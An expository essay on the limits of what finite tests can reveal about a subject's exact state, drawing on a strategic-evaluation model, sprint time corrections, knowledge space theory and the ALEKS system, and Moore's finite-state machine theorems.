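# Why limited testing cannot reveal a subject's exact state, and what evaluations can still establish

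## States, tests and the claim about them

An evaluation is a way of learning about a person or a system by interacting with it for a limited time. Examples include school examinations, job interviews, timed races and the benchmark tests that developers run on AI models. Someone sets questions or tasks, collects the responses and draws a conclusion that goes beyond them. A teacher may conclude that a student can multiply, for instance, because she got eighteen products out of twenty right. The most demanding conclusion would be a complete account of the subject, including every detail that could matter to any evaluator. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) maintains that no limited amount of interaction will in general provide such an account.

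The paper is mostly about whose interests an evaluation serves when, for example, a university grades its students or a law firm interviews applicants. The claim about limited interaction takes up one sentence in the set-up of a formal model. That sentence is relevant to tests of any kind, but it is easy to mistake for a stronger claim than it is.

### States and records

The model's two examples are a student whom a teacher tests on multiplication and an athlete who runs a 100-metre sprint. The student and the athlete are *subjects*, and whoever designs the test and draws the conclusion is the *evaluator*. A subject's *state* is a full description of that subject. Laufer and colleagues count two subjects as being in different states if they differ in any way that could matter to "some form of evaluation". The student's state therefore includes her aptitude at multiplication and how she acquired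 it. The athlete's state includes his sprinting ability, his prior training and the conditions of the race.

Under this rule, the relevant evaluation need not be the one at hand. A teacher marking a quiz may not care whether the student learned her multiplication tables in class or from a private tutor. But a school judging its own teaching would care, and that is enough to count these as two different states.

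A *test* is any limited interaction between an evaluator and a subject, whether the evaluator fixes the questions in advance or chooses each one based on the last answer. The *record* consists of the questions asked and the answers received, which are all the evaluator has at the end.

Sprint times show how different states come to share a record. Mureika (2000), in *"Back-of-the-envelope" wind and altitude correction for 100 metre sprint times*, derives a formula that converts a time t, run at an altitude of H metres with a tailwind of w metres per second, into the time the same run would have taken in still air at sea level:

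t₀ ≈ t × [1.027 − 0.027 × e^(−0.000125H) × (1 − wt/100)²]

A tailwind of 2 metres per second takes about a tenth of a second off the time of a man who runs 10.00 seconds, and 1,000 metres of altitude takes off about 0.03. Bruny Surin and Donovan Bailey both ran 9.84, but Surin had a tailwind of 0.2 metres per second and Bailey one of 0.7, so their corrected times are 9.85 and 9.88. Ato Boldon and Frank Fredericks both ran 9.86 into a headwind of 0.4. Their corrected times differ only because of altitude: 9.84 for Boldon in Athens, at 110 metres, and 9.86 for Fredericks in Lausanne, at 600. None of these readings shows how the men trained. A reading can also differ from the condition it measures. The official wind for Florence Griffith-Joyner's 10.49 was zero, but Mureika points to strong circumstantial evidence that the gauge malfunctioned, and thinks the mark should probably have been 10.60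 to 10.65.

Two states are *indistinguishable* by a set of tests if they give every possible record of those tests with the same probability. A *cell* is a group of states that a given test cannot separate. For example, if the state includes the conditions of a run and determines the time, all the states that yield 9.84 seconds on a stopwatch alone form one cell. When results depend partly on chance, states in different cells can also produce the same record. Suppose one student has a 90 per cent chance of getting each multiplication question right and another has an 80 per cent chance, with each answer independent of the rest. On a ten-question quiz, the stronger student gets a perfect score about 35 per cent of the time and the weaker one about 11 per cent. The quiz distinguishes the students because these probabilities differ, but a single perfect score could have come from either.

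### Properties

Evaluators seldom want a full description of the subject's state. They want to know whether the student can multiply two-digit numbers, or whether the athlete is fast enough for the team. Each of these is a *property*, which is a set of states. The first property is the set of all states in which the student can multiply two-digit numbers, however much those states differ in other ways.

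The same construction appears in decision theory. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed" and an event as a set of states. One example is a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, states. The one brown egg in the dozen is rotten in 2,048 of these states, exactly one egg is rotten in 12, and at least one is rotten in 4,095. Someone who breaks open the brown egg learns whether it is rotten, but 2,048 states of the dozen remain possible. She has learned a property, meaning that the true state lies in a certain set. To learn the exact state, she would have to narrow that set to one state.

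A description of the whole universe, past, present and future, would remove the need for any other model, but it would be vague, and Savage doubted that anyone could make it precise without losing its generality. Smaller worlds fitted to the problem are often simpler. The rule that Laufer and colleagues adopt is closer to describing the universe than to Savage's example of the eggs, because "some form of evaluation" has no obvious limit. This does little harm to their claim, which requires only that there be very many states. But the claim is about fine descriptions and can be false for coarse ones. If the student is described only as knowing or not knowing what six times seven is, one question reveals her exact state, provided she neither guesses nor slips.

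### The model of 2023

The model has three players. Society wants to find the people who have some property but cannot assess them itself, so it leaves the job to an evaluator with interests of its own. The third player is the subject, who wants to pass. Within the set S of all states, Laufer and colleagues pick out four subsets:

- Iₛ, the states that have the property society cares about;
- Iₑ, the states that have the property the evaluator cares about;
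- P, the states in which the subject passes the test;
- R, the states the subject can reach from her initial state with the effort she has to spend, whether she puts it into real improvement or into preparing for the test.

She can pass if and only if R and P have a state in common.

A deliberately cartoonish example shows how the sets differ. A law firm wants to hire people from affluent families and uses golf as a sign of affluence. An able graduate who learned golf on a law-school programme and gets the job is in Iₛ and P but outside Iₑ. An equally able graduate who grew up playing golf, but falls ill on the day of the interview and fails, is in Iₛ and Iₑ but outside P. Laufer and colleagues used the marathon as an example that depends on R. In 2023 no one had run one in under two hours in fully approved conditions, and they left open whether any state lay in all four sets. Sabastian Sawe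 ran 1:59:30 in London on 26 April 2026, and World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirms the time as a world record. His finish time was enough to establish that such a state exists, although nobody could fully describe his condition that morning.

Laufer and colleagues also use the word "indistinguishable", but they mean that two states belong to exactly the same sets among the four, which gives 2⁴, or 16, classes. These classes don't depend on what a test can detect. Two able graduates who took up golf for different reasons may be in the same class, even though a single question would tell them apart. Two candidates may also give word-for-word the same interview but be in different classes because one of them is lying about her experience.

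*Strategic Evaluation*, a later paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues with the same main title, presents a successor to the model for AI. In it, a developer of language models faces an evaluator who can test only some of the capabilities that matter to society.

Laufer and colleagues apply the claim about limited interaction to P. They argue that because the set of states is enormous and states may differ in ways that are hard to discern, it is generally impossible to evaluate a property perfectly, and P may differ from both Iₛ and Iₑ. An evaluator passes or fails a subject based on the record, so if the state determines the record, all the states in a cell get the same result. Suppose one cell contains both a student who can multiply and a student who has memorised the answers to this particular quiz. Any pass mark will either pass both students or fail both. Finer states and shorter tests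 leave more room for mixed cells like this, which is why the passing states so rarely match the property sought.

Even so, an evaluator can make P match a property exactly without knowing the state, provided every cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside the property. Breaking the brown egg is a test that meets this condition. A mixed cell rules out a perfect match, but Laufer and colleagues don't argue that every property of interest must have one. They hardly need to, since they claim only that P *might* differ from the property. Better testing also wouldn't close one of the gaps that concerns them most, because a law firm that knew each applicant's exact state would, left to itself, continue to hire for family background.

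### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the claim seems to run like this:

1. If two subjects differ in any way relevant to some evaluation, they are in different states.
2. A limited test ends in one of a limited stock of records.
3. So, for any limited test, many states could have produced the same record.
4. If more than one state could have produced a record, the record does not fix the subject's state.
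5. So a limited test does not, in general, reveal the subject's exact state.

Premise 1 is a definition, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. Step 4 is close to a truism, provided the evaluator had no prior grounds for excluding every candidate but one. Step 3, however, does not follow from the two premises, because premise 1 guarantees only that subjects who differ are in different states, not that there are many ways to differ. The argument also needs the premise that either there are more states than records, in which case step 3 follows by counting, or the test misses some relevant difference.

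A single test may not separate every pair of states, even if some test exists for each pair. A question about tutors separates one pair and an altimeter another, but a limited test can include only so many questions.

Laufer and colleagues do not set out these steps. They observe that states capture fine-grained differences and infer, in one sentence and without proof, that "it will not in general be possible to learn their precise state" from limited interaction. The words "in general" are needed because there are exceptions. If an evaluator asks whether any egg in Savage's dozen is rotten, a true "yes" leaves 4,095 possible states, but a true "no" leaves only one. The claim can therefore only be that an evaluator cannot count on getting a record that identifies the exact state, though some records do.

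That is a reasonable assumption in a model of strategic behaviour. Anyone who uses the sentence to draw a conclusion about examinations or AI benchmarks has to ask why it is true, and there are three possible reasons. First, there may be fewer possible records than states, so that some states produce the same record. A longer test then narrows the possibilities, even if it never identifies the exact state. Second, there may be states in which the subject would respond identically to every test, so extra questions don't help. Third, the test may change the state. A student can discover a method halfway through a quiz, so that she is no longer in her starting state when the teacher receives her paper.

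The paper's wording best fits a shortage of records, since it appeals to the number of distinctions among the states. Its remark about hard-to-discern differences hints at states that tests cannot separate, but the paper does not claim that any exist. The model does not include tests that alter the state. Its subject moves from one state to another by her own effort before the evaluation, and the questions do not change her state.

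### Two claims that do not follow

Evaluators can still learn about a subject's state from a limited test record. They can rule out every state that could not have produced the record, and even where chance affects the results, the record makes some states more probable than others. Laufer and colleagues say that in a good evaluation, all probable and feasible states pass if and only if they serve society's interests. Under this standard, results must match only one property of a state, whether it serves those interests, and only across the states that subjects are likely to be in and able to reach. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard in full without knowing any subject's exact state.

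Evaluations can be reliable and valid without revealing a subject's exact state. *Reliability* is how far a score would repeat if the same subject took an equivalent test again, and *validity* is how far the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from the score. A test may even be more reliable because it does not capture the exact state. Its score can repeat from Monday to Thursday because it is insensitive to most of what has changed in between, whereas a test that registered the full state, including the conditions of the day, would hardly ever give the same result twice. But repeatability alone is worth little. A study of 200 American colleges and universities, cited by Laufer and colleagues, found that A's rose from 15 per cent of letter grades in 1960 to 43 per cent in 2009. If every grade were an A, grades would repeat perfectly but would no longer support any conclusion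 about which students had excelled.

Suppose a student sleeps badly and fails a test she would normally pass. A teacher would call this measurement error, and if such cases are common, the test has low reliability. In the model, the bad night is part of her state, and she is in Iₛ and outside P. Both descriptions are correct. How often this happens and how much it changes the scores depend on the students and the test, and we cannot work them out from the number of states.

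## More states than possible results

A limited test may be unable to reveal a subject's exact state for several reasons. The easiest to prove is that there are more states than possible results, and the proof shows how much this conclusion depends on how the evaluator describes the states.

### The counting bound

Suppose a test has n questions with k possible answers each. If the evaluator fixes the questions in advance, there are kⁿ possible records, each a string of n answers. The same limit holds for an adaptive test, even though the evaluator can draw on a larger stock of questions. The evaluator's rule picks the first question before any answer has come in, so there are at most k records after one question. For each of these, the rule picks one next question, so there are at most k² records after two, and so on up to kⁿ. Stopping early cannot raise the total. Choosing questions by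 rolling dice will produce a greater variety of records, but for any given sequence of rolls the limit is still kⁿ, and the rolls carry no information about the subject.

A series of n tests, each with k possible results, can produce at most kⁿ different records. If the subject could be in any of N states, and N is greater than kⁿ, some states must share a record. On average, each possible record is consistent with at least N/kⁿ states.

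A multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10 contains 100 facts. If an evaluator describes a student only by which of these facts the student knows, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A quiz of 20 items, each marked right or wrong, has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible results, so there are on average 2⁸⁰ states, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, for each result. If every item tests a different fact and the student neither slips nor guesses, each result leaves exactly 2⁸⁰ possible states, because the quiz shows which of 20 facts the student knows and does not test the other 80.

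The same reasoning limits the evaluator's chance of guessing the state. She can name only one state for each record, so she can name at most 2²⁰ states, and she will be right only if the student is in one of them. If all 2¹⁰⁰ states have equal priors, her chance of being right is at most 2²⁰/2¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁸⁰. Random slips do not raise this limit. To find her chance of being right, we multiply the prior of the state she names for each record by the probability that this state produces the record, then add the results for all 2²⁰ records. Each term is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the sum is at most 2⁻⁸⁰.

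With unequal priors, the limit is the sum of the 2²⁰ largest, which may be close to 1. A teacher who knows that 99 per cent of her pupils have mastered the whole table can guess, without asking a question, that any given pupil has mastered it, and she will be right 99 times in 100. But her accuracy would come from what she already knew about the class, not from the quiz.

By the standard of Laufer and colleagues, a list of known facts is still a coarse description, since it omits how the student learned them. Suppose she may have memorised each product or may work it out from a neighbouring one. Each fact is then unknown, memorised or worked out, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ states, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Even a quiz on all 100 facts would have only 2¹⁰⁰ possible records. A perfect score would leave 2¹⁰⁰ states open, one for each way of assigning the two routes to the 100 facts. The evaluator could also ask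 about the routes, but each question lengthens the test, and someone could refine the description further by adding the date she learned each fact.

### When answers are sometimes wrong

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, extends the argument to answers that are not perfect evidence. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, so 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely states amount to 100 bits. Let S be the state, R the record, and H(S|R) the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, once the evaluator has the record. If she then names a state and is wrong with probability Pₑ,

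H(S|R) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ × log₂(N − 1)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with probability p. The right-hand side has two parts: the uncertainty about whether her guess is wrong, and, in the cases where it is, the uncertainty about which of the other N − 1 states is the true one. The remaining uncertainty cannot exceed the two together. It follows that an evaluator who is still very uncertain after the test must often be wrong. If the priors are equal and the record carries I bits of information about the state, the inequality gives

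Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ N

For the 20-item quiz, where I is at most 20, the inequality implies only that the evaluator is wrong at least 79 per cent of the time. This is much weaker than the counting bound. The inequality is more useful when the answers are noisy.

Suppose each answer has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, so that a student who knows a fact appears not to know it, or the reverse. A yes-or-no question then provides at most 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.531 bits. Since 100 / 0.531 ≈ 188.3, an evaluator needs about 189 questions to be nearly certain of the state, compared with 100 if there were no errors. Choosing the questions adaptively does not raise the limit of 0.531 bits per question.

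An ordinary quiz would need far more than 189 questions. To get near that number, the evaluator would have to ask questions that each depended on a carefully designed combination of many facts. If she asks about each fact once, the chance that all 100 answers are accurate is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If she asks about each fact nine times and takes the majority answer, she will get the whole table right about 91 per cent of the time, but this requires 900 questions and assumes that the student neither tires nor learns anything during the quiz.

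### Longer answers

So far each answer has been one of two marks, but people also write essays and give interviews. A 200-character answer using 26 letters and a space has 27²⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10²⁸⁶. The multiplication table has only 10³⁰ states, so counting no longer proves that at least two states share a record. When answers can be this long, counting alone cannot establish the claim about limited tests.

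A long record may carry little information about the state. A student who is asked for 7 × 8 may write "56" or "fifty-six", or add a paragraph about disliking the seven times table. If her choice of words does not depend on which other facts she knows, we learn nothing from it about whether she knows them. If all 2¹⁰⁰ states are equally likely beforehand, an interview whose content depends only on which of 20 facts she knows carries at most 20 bits of information about the state, however long the transcript is.

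Open answers often reveal more than a mark would. A student who gives 15 as the product of 7 and 8 has probably added them, and one who gives 54 may be thinking of 6 × 9. A single request to write out the whole table could settle all 100 facts in a few minutes. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how much a test can reveal, and an open-ended test may well settle everything in a coarse description of the subject. The counting argument works against interviews only if the description contains more than the informative part of the transcript can settle. Laufer and colleagues' rule probably ensures this, because it includes any difference that could matter to any evaluation. The conclusion might not hold under a narrower rule.

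### States with structure

The multiplication example also unrealistically treats the 100 facts as unrelated. A student who knows 7 × 8 will nearly always know 8 × 7. If each such pair counts as one fact, 55 facts remain, and there are 2⁵⁵ states. A 20-item quiz then leaves 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) of them possible, instead of 2⁸⁰. Further connections would reduce the number again. This objection is more serious than the one about interviews, because if enough combinations of knowledge never occur, there may be enough possible records to match the states that remain.

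Knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, is a mathematical treatment of such connections. As Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, explain, the theory divides a school subject into topics, each of which is a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients. A *knowledge state* is the set of topics that a student has mastered. A *knowledge structure* is the collection of all the sets that could be some student's knowledge state, and it always includes the empty set and the full set. One of their toy structures has four topics, a, b, c and d, and eight knowledge states:

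∅, {a}, {d}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c, d}

Four topics could be multiplying single digits (a), multiplying a two-digit number by a single digit (b), multiplying two two-digit numbers (c), and reading a clock (d). Then a is a prerequisite for b, and b for c, while d is unrelated to the others. Four unrelated topics would give 16 possible sets of mastered topics, but these prerequisites rule out the eight that contain b without a, or c without b.

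If the student never slips or guesses, three questions are enough to find her knowledge state. The evaluator starts with b, because four of the eight states contain it. If the student gets it right, the next question is on c, and if she gets it wrong, the next is on a. The second answer reduces the four remaining states to two, and a question on d decides between them. Three right-or-wrong answers have 2³, or eight, possible records. Choosing questions adaptively does not increase that number, but here it lets the evaluator match each record to a different state. A quiz with fixed questions would have to include all four topics.

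An evaluator needs at least log₂ N error-free yes-or-no questions to be sure of separating N states. Prerequisites lower this minimum by reducing N. In another example from Doignon and Falmagne, with ten topics from beginning algebra, only 34 of the 1,024 possible sets of topics are knowledge states, so the minimum falls from ten questions to six.

Learning spaces, the structures recommended for teaching, satisfy two further conditions. A student can always move from a smaller knowledge state to a larger one that includes it by mastering one topic at a time, and knowing more never prevents her from learning something new.

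### The ALEKS system

ALEKS (Assessment and Learning in Knowledge Spaces) is a commercial teaching program that applies the theory on a large scale. Doignon and Falmagne report that its domain for beginning algebra may contain as many as 650 topics and many millions of feasible knowledge states, and that the program can assess a student in 25 to 35 questions. This is possible in principle because 25 error-free yes-or-no answers can separate about 34 million states, and 35 can separate about 34 billion. In *Assessing Mathematical Knowledge in a Learning Space*, Falmagne, Cosyn and colleagues describe a version with 250 topics and about 10⁷ states. The base-2 logarithm of 10⁷ is 23.3, so 24 questions could be enough if each one halved the remaining states. If no topic were a prerequisite for another, the evaluator would need 250 questions.

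The program begins with a prior probability for every knowledge state, which it can base on earlier students' results. It then asks about a topic that the student has close to an even chance of knowing, as in the toy example. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every state that agrees with the answer by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues, 2021) gives the factors as about 35 for a correct answer, 5 for an incorrect one and 50 for "I don't know". A topic that starts at 50 per cent therefore rises to 97 per cent after a correct answer but falls only to 17 per cent after an incorrect one. A correct answer has the larger factor because most questions require an open answer, which makes lucky guesses rare, while students often slip on topics they know.

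Cosyn, Doble and colleagues (2013) later wrote a chapter with the same title as the paper by Falmagne and colleagues, *Assessing Mathematical Knowledge in a Learning Space*. In it, they estimated the rate of careless errors for 143 topics in elementary mathematics and found a median of 19 per cent. With that error rate and no lucky guesses, a question with two possible marks carries at most about 0.63 bits, so 23.3 bits would take about 37 questions, slightly more than the program asks. The "I don't know" button and the priors help to make up the difference.

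Falmagne and colleagues follow one student through an arithmetic test with 108 topics and 57,147 knowledge states. They conclude that 24 questions were enough to "pinpoint the student's knowledge state", but their own figures are less decisive. The program's uncertainty about the state, measured with natural logarithms, started at 10.20, and the lowest value they show is 3.06. That is as much uncertainty as 21 equally likely states would leave. By Fano's inequality, the probability that the program's best guess was wrong was still at least 23 per cent. The best guess may well have been far more probable than any other single state, but the test did not establish that it was the student's actual state.

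In larger courses, the logarithm can't explain why the test is so short. Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues describe a college placement test with 314 topics and about 10²³ knowledge states, or roughly 2⁷⁷. They note that if all these states were equally likely, an algorithm that eliminated half of them with each question would still need 77 questions in the worst case. The program asks at most 30, and one does not count towards the result. Each of the other 29 answers can be correct, incorrect or "I don't know", so there are at most 3²⁹ possible records, or about 7 × 10¹³. By the counting bound, each record would leave more than a billion states on average, even if no student ever made a mistake. Matayoshi's *Approximately counting and sampling knowledge states* reports that standard statistical techniques cannot estimate the number of states for many of the structures in use.

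ALEKS can use so few questions because it has informative priors and accepts an approximate answer. At the end of a test, it typically counts a topic as known if its probability is above 80 per cent and as unknown if it is below 20 per cent. It labels the rest uncertain and leaves them out of the reported knowledge state. Most tests end because they reach the maximum number of questions, with some topics still undecided. If several states tie for the highest probability, the program picks one at random. Cosyn, Doble and colleagues defend this by arguing that the tied states are very similar, so further questions would burden the student heavily for little benefit.

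### How accurate the approximation is

Each ALEKS test includes an extra problem on a random topic, which the program ignores when it works out the student's knowledge state. Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues compared students' answers to this problem with the program's predictions in three courses. The fourth column of the table below gives the accuracy of a trivial method that always predicts the more common result in that course.

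| Course | Tests | Correct predictions | Trivial method | Topics left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 162,900 | 80.1% | 60.8% | 17.0% |
| College algebra | 174,073 | 80.8% | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| College placement | 2,775,432 | 81.4% | 50.9% | 16.8% |

The program clearly infers a good deal about topics it has not tested. Some of its failures must also come from careless mistakes by students who knew the topic, so these figures probably understate how accurately it assesses what students know.

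However, finding the exact knowledge state requires judging every topic correctly. If the program had a 99 per cent chance of being right about each of 314 topics, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right only 4 per cent of the time. On the actual placement test, it leaves an average of about 53 topics uncertain. Students answered 45 per cent of the extra problems on such topics correctly, which suggests that the typical report omits about two dozen topics that the student could have got right.

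Most of the accuracy comes early, some of it before the test begins. On the placement test, Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues found little change after the tenth question. In elementary mathematics, Cosyn, Doble and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual answers. The median across topics was already 0.19 before the first question and rose to about 0.46 by the end.

A shorter test leaves more topics uncertain. In *An Evaluation of a Placement Assessment for an Adaptive Learning System*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues studied a newer version for schools, which uses a neural network to estimate the probabilities. It covers up to 501 topics with at most 16 questions, including the extra problem. In 116,276 tests, students answered 83 per cent of the extra problems correctly when the program had classed the topic as known and 8 per cent when it had classed it as unknown. But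 the program left 24 per cent of topics uncertain.

The main study of reliability tests whether a student would get a similar score on a second test, not whether the same knowledge state would come up again. In *A Data-Based Simulation Study of Reliability for an Adaptive Assessment*, Doble, Matayoshi and colleagues used the placement tests of 742,851 students, which had produced 729,398 different knowledge states. They had no data from students who took the test twice without studying in between, so they simulated a second test for each student, using the rates at which similar students had answered the extra problems. The correlation between the two scores was 0.958. But each score was only the percentage of topics in the knowledge state, and two students can have the same percentage without sharing a single topic. The simulation also assumed that the first result was the student's true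 state. Even for the percentage, the standard error was as high as 9.1 points, or about 29 topics, for students who scored between 60 and 70 per cent.

All these evaluations come from people at ALEKS or its owner, McGraw Hill, including Falmagne. The samples are very large, and the extra problem is a fair check on the predictions, but independent studies would be more persuasive. Doignon and Falmagne also cite a comparison by Ahlgren and Harper at the University of Illinois, which began using ALEKS for mathematics placement in 2007. Compared with 2006, withdrawals from its standard first calculus course were 49 per cent lower in 2007 and 81 per cent lower in 2008. This is encouraging, but students could also study with the program and retake the test, so more accurate placement may not fully explain the drop.

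### What the structure buys and what it costs

Prerequisites allow an evaluator to draw conclusions about hundreds of topics from a few dozen answers, and they make the results easier to use. Falmagne and colleagues give the example of a student who had mastered 134 topics in beginning algebra. Within the structure, 14 topics were enough to specify her whole knowledge state, five at the upper edge of what she knew and nine that she was ready to learn next. When students studied a topic that the program had identified as one they were ready to learn, the median success rate across topics was 92 per cent. A teacher can benefit from this even if the reported knowledge state is slightly wrong.

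The tradeoff is a much coarser description of the student. A knowledge state lists the topics she has mastered, but not how she learned them, how securely she knows them or whether she slept badly the night before. It is a property, meaning the set of all full states in which a student has mastered exactly those topics. Even a perfect ALEKS test would identify this very detailed property but leave the student's exact state unknown. ALEKS's success is therefore consistent with the claim that limited testing cannot reveal an exact state, but it shows that the claim rules out much less than it may seem to.

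The result also depends on the priors. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of two states' probabilities after a test equals their prior ratio multiplied by the ratio of how likely each state was to produce the record. If both were equally likely to produce it, the test leaves the prior ratio unchanged, and the program can favour one state only because it was more common among earlier students. This works well for typical students, but less well for a student with an unusual combination of strengths and gaps.

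Doignon and Falmagne cite a theorem that the probability assigned to a student's true knowledge state approaches 1 as the questions continue. The theorem assumes that students make no careless errors or lucky guesses, and that the true state is in the structure, which depends on whether the prerequisites are right. It sets no limit on the number of questions needed.

Researchers work out the prerequisites by asking experienced teachers whether a student who has failed one topic is "practically certain" to fail another. They then refine the answers with data from past tests. For example, if students who fail two topics also fail a third often enough, the researchers may remove the knowledge states that contain the third topic but neither of the first two. Doignon and Falmagne regard most of the removed states as false. But a structure that excludes a rare combination of topics will misdescribe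 the few students who have it.

Suppose such a student can multiply two two-digit numbers by a method she learned at home, but doesn't recognise the layout her school uses for multiplying a two-digit number by a single digit. She knows c but not b, a combination that the toy structure excludes. The evaluator asks about b, gets a wrong answer, and moves on to a and d. These three answers leave only one knowledge state, which does not contain c. The evaluator has no reason to doubt this result, because every answer was consistent with the structure and he never asked about c, which would have exposed the mistake.

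## States that tests cannot separate, and tests that change the state

One more question would have exposed the mistake about the student with the home-made method of multiplication, and the counting bound also concerns tests that end too soon. Other tests would fail however long they ran, because two states always lead to the same answers or because asking one question changes the state that the next question was meant to test. Edward F. Moore analysed both problems in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), using imaginary machines, some small enough that a reader can check the arguments by hand.

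### Finite-state machines

A *finite-state machine* is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each input produces an output, which the evaluator sees, and moves the machine to a next state that depends only on the input and the present state. Soucha (2019), in *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines*, gives the example of a coin-operated turnstile. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. A coin unlocks the bar, and further coins change nothing. Pushing an unlocked bar lets one person through and locks it again, while a locked bar doesn't move when pushed.

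*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) defines such a machine as a set of states S, a function Δ that gives the next state for every state and input, and a function F that gives each state's output. It specifies no starting state, because that is what the evaluator is trying to find. She can see this machine's output before she does anything, whereas the turnstile responds only when someone acts on it. The theory is much the same for both.

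The evaluator may not know the machine's diagram (its full list of states and transitions), or she may know the diagram but not which state the machine was in when the test began. Laufer and colleagues use "state" to cover both kinds of fact. These machines are deterministic, so chance plays no part in the results that follow.

### Differences that never show

Suppose a turnstile also keeps track of whether it has taken an odd or an even number of coins, but this never affects its behavior. It now has four states instead of two. The two locked states respond identically to every sequence of coins and pushes, so no test can separate them. States like these are called *equivalent*. Calude and Khoussainov's paper describes an even smaller example, a machine with two states that both show 0. Whatever the input, the machine stays in the state it started in, so nobody can tell it from a machine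 with only one such state.

Two states are equivalent only if no combination of inputs and outputs can tell them apart, which is a much stronger condition than giving the same reading on one instrument. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) describes a Geiger counter that gives the same reading 1 metre from a 100-microcurie cobalt-60 source and 2 metres from a 400-microcurie caesium-137 source. These states are not equivalent if an observer who can also measure distance can tell them apart, as might be possible here.

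An evaluator who has the diagram can find all the equivalent states. She first groups the states by their outputs. If some input sends two members of a group to different groups, she separates them, repeating until no group needs splitting. Each round adds at least one group, so a machine with n states needs fewer than n rounds. Any states still together at the end are equivalent. Merging each group into a single state produces the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and Calude and colleagues prove that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states.

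If a smaller machine behaves in exactly the same way, equivalent states may not need to count as different. Under Laufer and colleagues' rule, whether they do depends on which evaluations are possible. If evaluators can only insert coins and push the bar, the two locked states are one state by definition, so there is no difference for a test to detect. If an engineer can also open the case to audit the takings, the states differ, but inserting coins and pushing the bar cannot separate them. Laufer and colleagues' examples favour including such other evaluations, because an evaluator would often learn about the conditions of a race from a wind gauge and about a student's past teaching from a school record. Tests therefore face inseparable states only when the evaluator has fewer ways to investigate the subject than the description of the state assumes.

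Neural networks provide exact examples of different states that black-box tests cannot separate. If someone swaps two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, the stored numbers change but the network computes the same function. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orderings, and black-box testing cannot reveal which one a network has, though few evaluators would care. A difference that matters and never shows would be more worrying, but certain examples are harder to find, especially in people, because an evaluator can ask a person almost anything and a difference that is invisible today may show next year.

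### Moore's theorem on the starting state

Moore's best-known example has no equivalent states. It is a machine with four states and two inputs, 0 and 1:

| State | Shows | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The evaluator has this table and wants to know which state the machine was in when she received it. She can tell any two states apart. State 4 is the only one that shows 1. Input 0 separates state 2 from states 1 and 3, because state 2 moves to state 1, which shows 0, while the other two move to state 4. Input 1 separates state 1 from state 3, because state 1 moves to state 3, which shows 0, while state 3 moves to state 4. Two readings of 0 or 1 have four possible results, so having four states doesn't by itself rule out identifying the original one.

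Yet no test is guaranteed to find the starting state. Suppose the machine shows 0, so it must be in state 1, 2 or 3. The evaluator's first input can only be 0 or 1. If it is 0, a machine that began in state 1 and a machine that began in state 3 will both be in state 4. They have shown the same outputs so far, and they will respond identically to all later inputs, because a machine's future outputs depend only on its present state and the inputs to come. If the first input is 1, machines that began in states 1 and 2 will both be in state 3 and will be indistinguishable for the same reason. Choosing later inputs adaptively doesn't help, because after the first input two of the possible starting states have already led to the same state.

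She can still identify the starting state in some cases, depending on which state it is and which input she tries first. She can recognize state 4 at once. If the machine starts in state 2 and her first input is 0, it shows 0 again, which neither of the other candidates would do. A first input of 1 identifies state 3 in the same way. No test can identify state 1. If all four states are equally likely, she will name the right one three times in four, whichever input she tries first, and a longer test cannot improve on that.

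After a single input, however, she always knows which state the machine is in *now*. For example, if it showed 0, received input 0 and then showed 1, it is in state 4. An evaluator who has the diagram can find the present state of any machine without equivalent states. She takes any two candidates for the present state and applies a sequence of inputs that separates them. The outputs rule out at least one of the two, so n candidates require at most n − 1 rounds. A test can therefore identify the subject's exact final state without identifying its initial state.

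*Testing, Optimization, and Games*, by Yannakakis, shows a four-state machine whose starting state an adaptive test always finds. Calude and colleagues' summary of earlier work, that it is impossible to determine the initial state of an automaton, is therefore too strong as a general statement. A fast algorithm can determine from a machine's diagram whether such a test exists, and if one does, its length need only grow with the square of the number of states. If the evaluator has to fix all the inputs in advance, the shortest successful test may be exponentially long. Adaptive questioning can therefore shorten these tests, but it does not relax the counting bound.

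### The cost of identifying an unknown machine

An evaluator without the diagram has a much harder task. Moore's standard example is the combination lock. In Yannakakis's version, it has n states in a row and d possible inputs. In each state, one input moves the lock a step forward and the others move it back. Only the last state gives a different output, so the evaluator has to find the right sequence of n − 1 inputs among dⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences. With ten digits and five states, the lock has a four-digit code with 10,000 possibilities.

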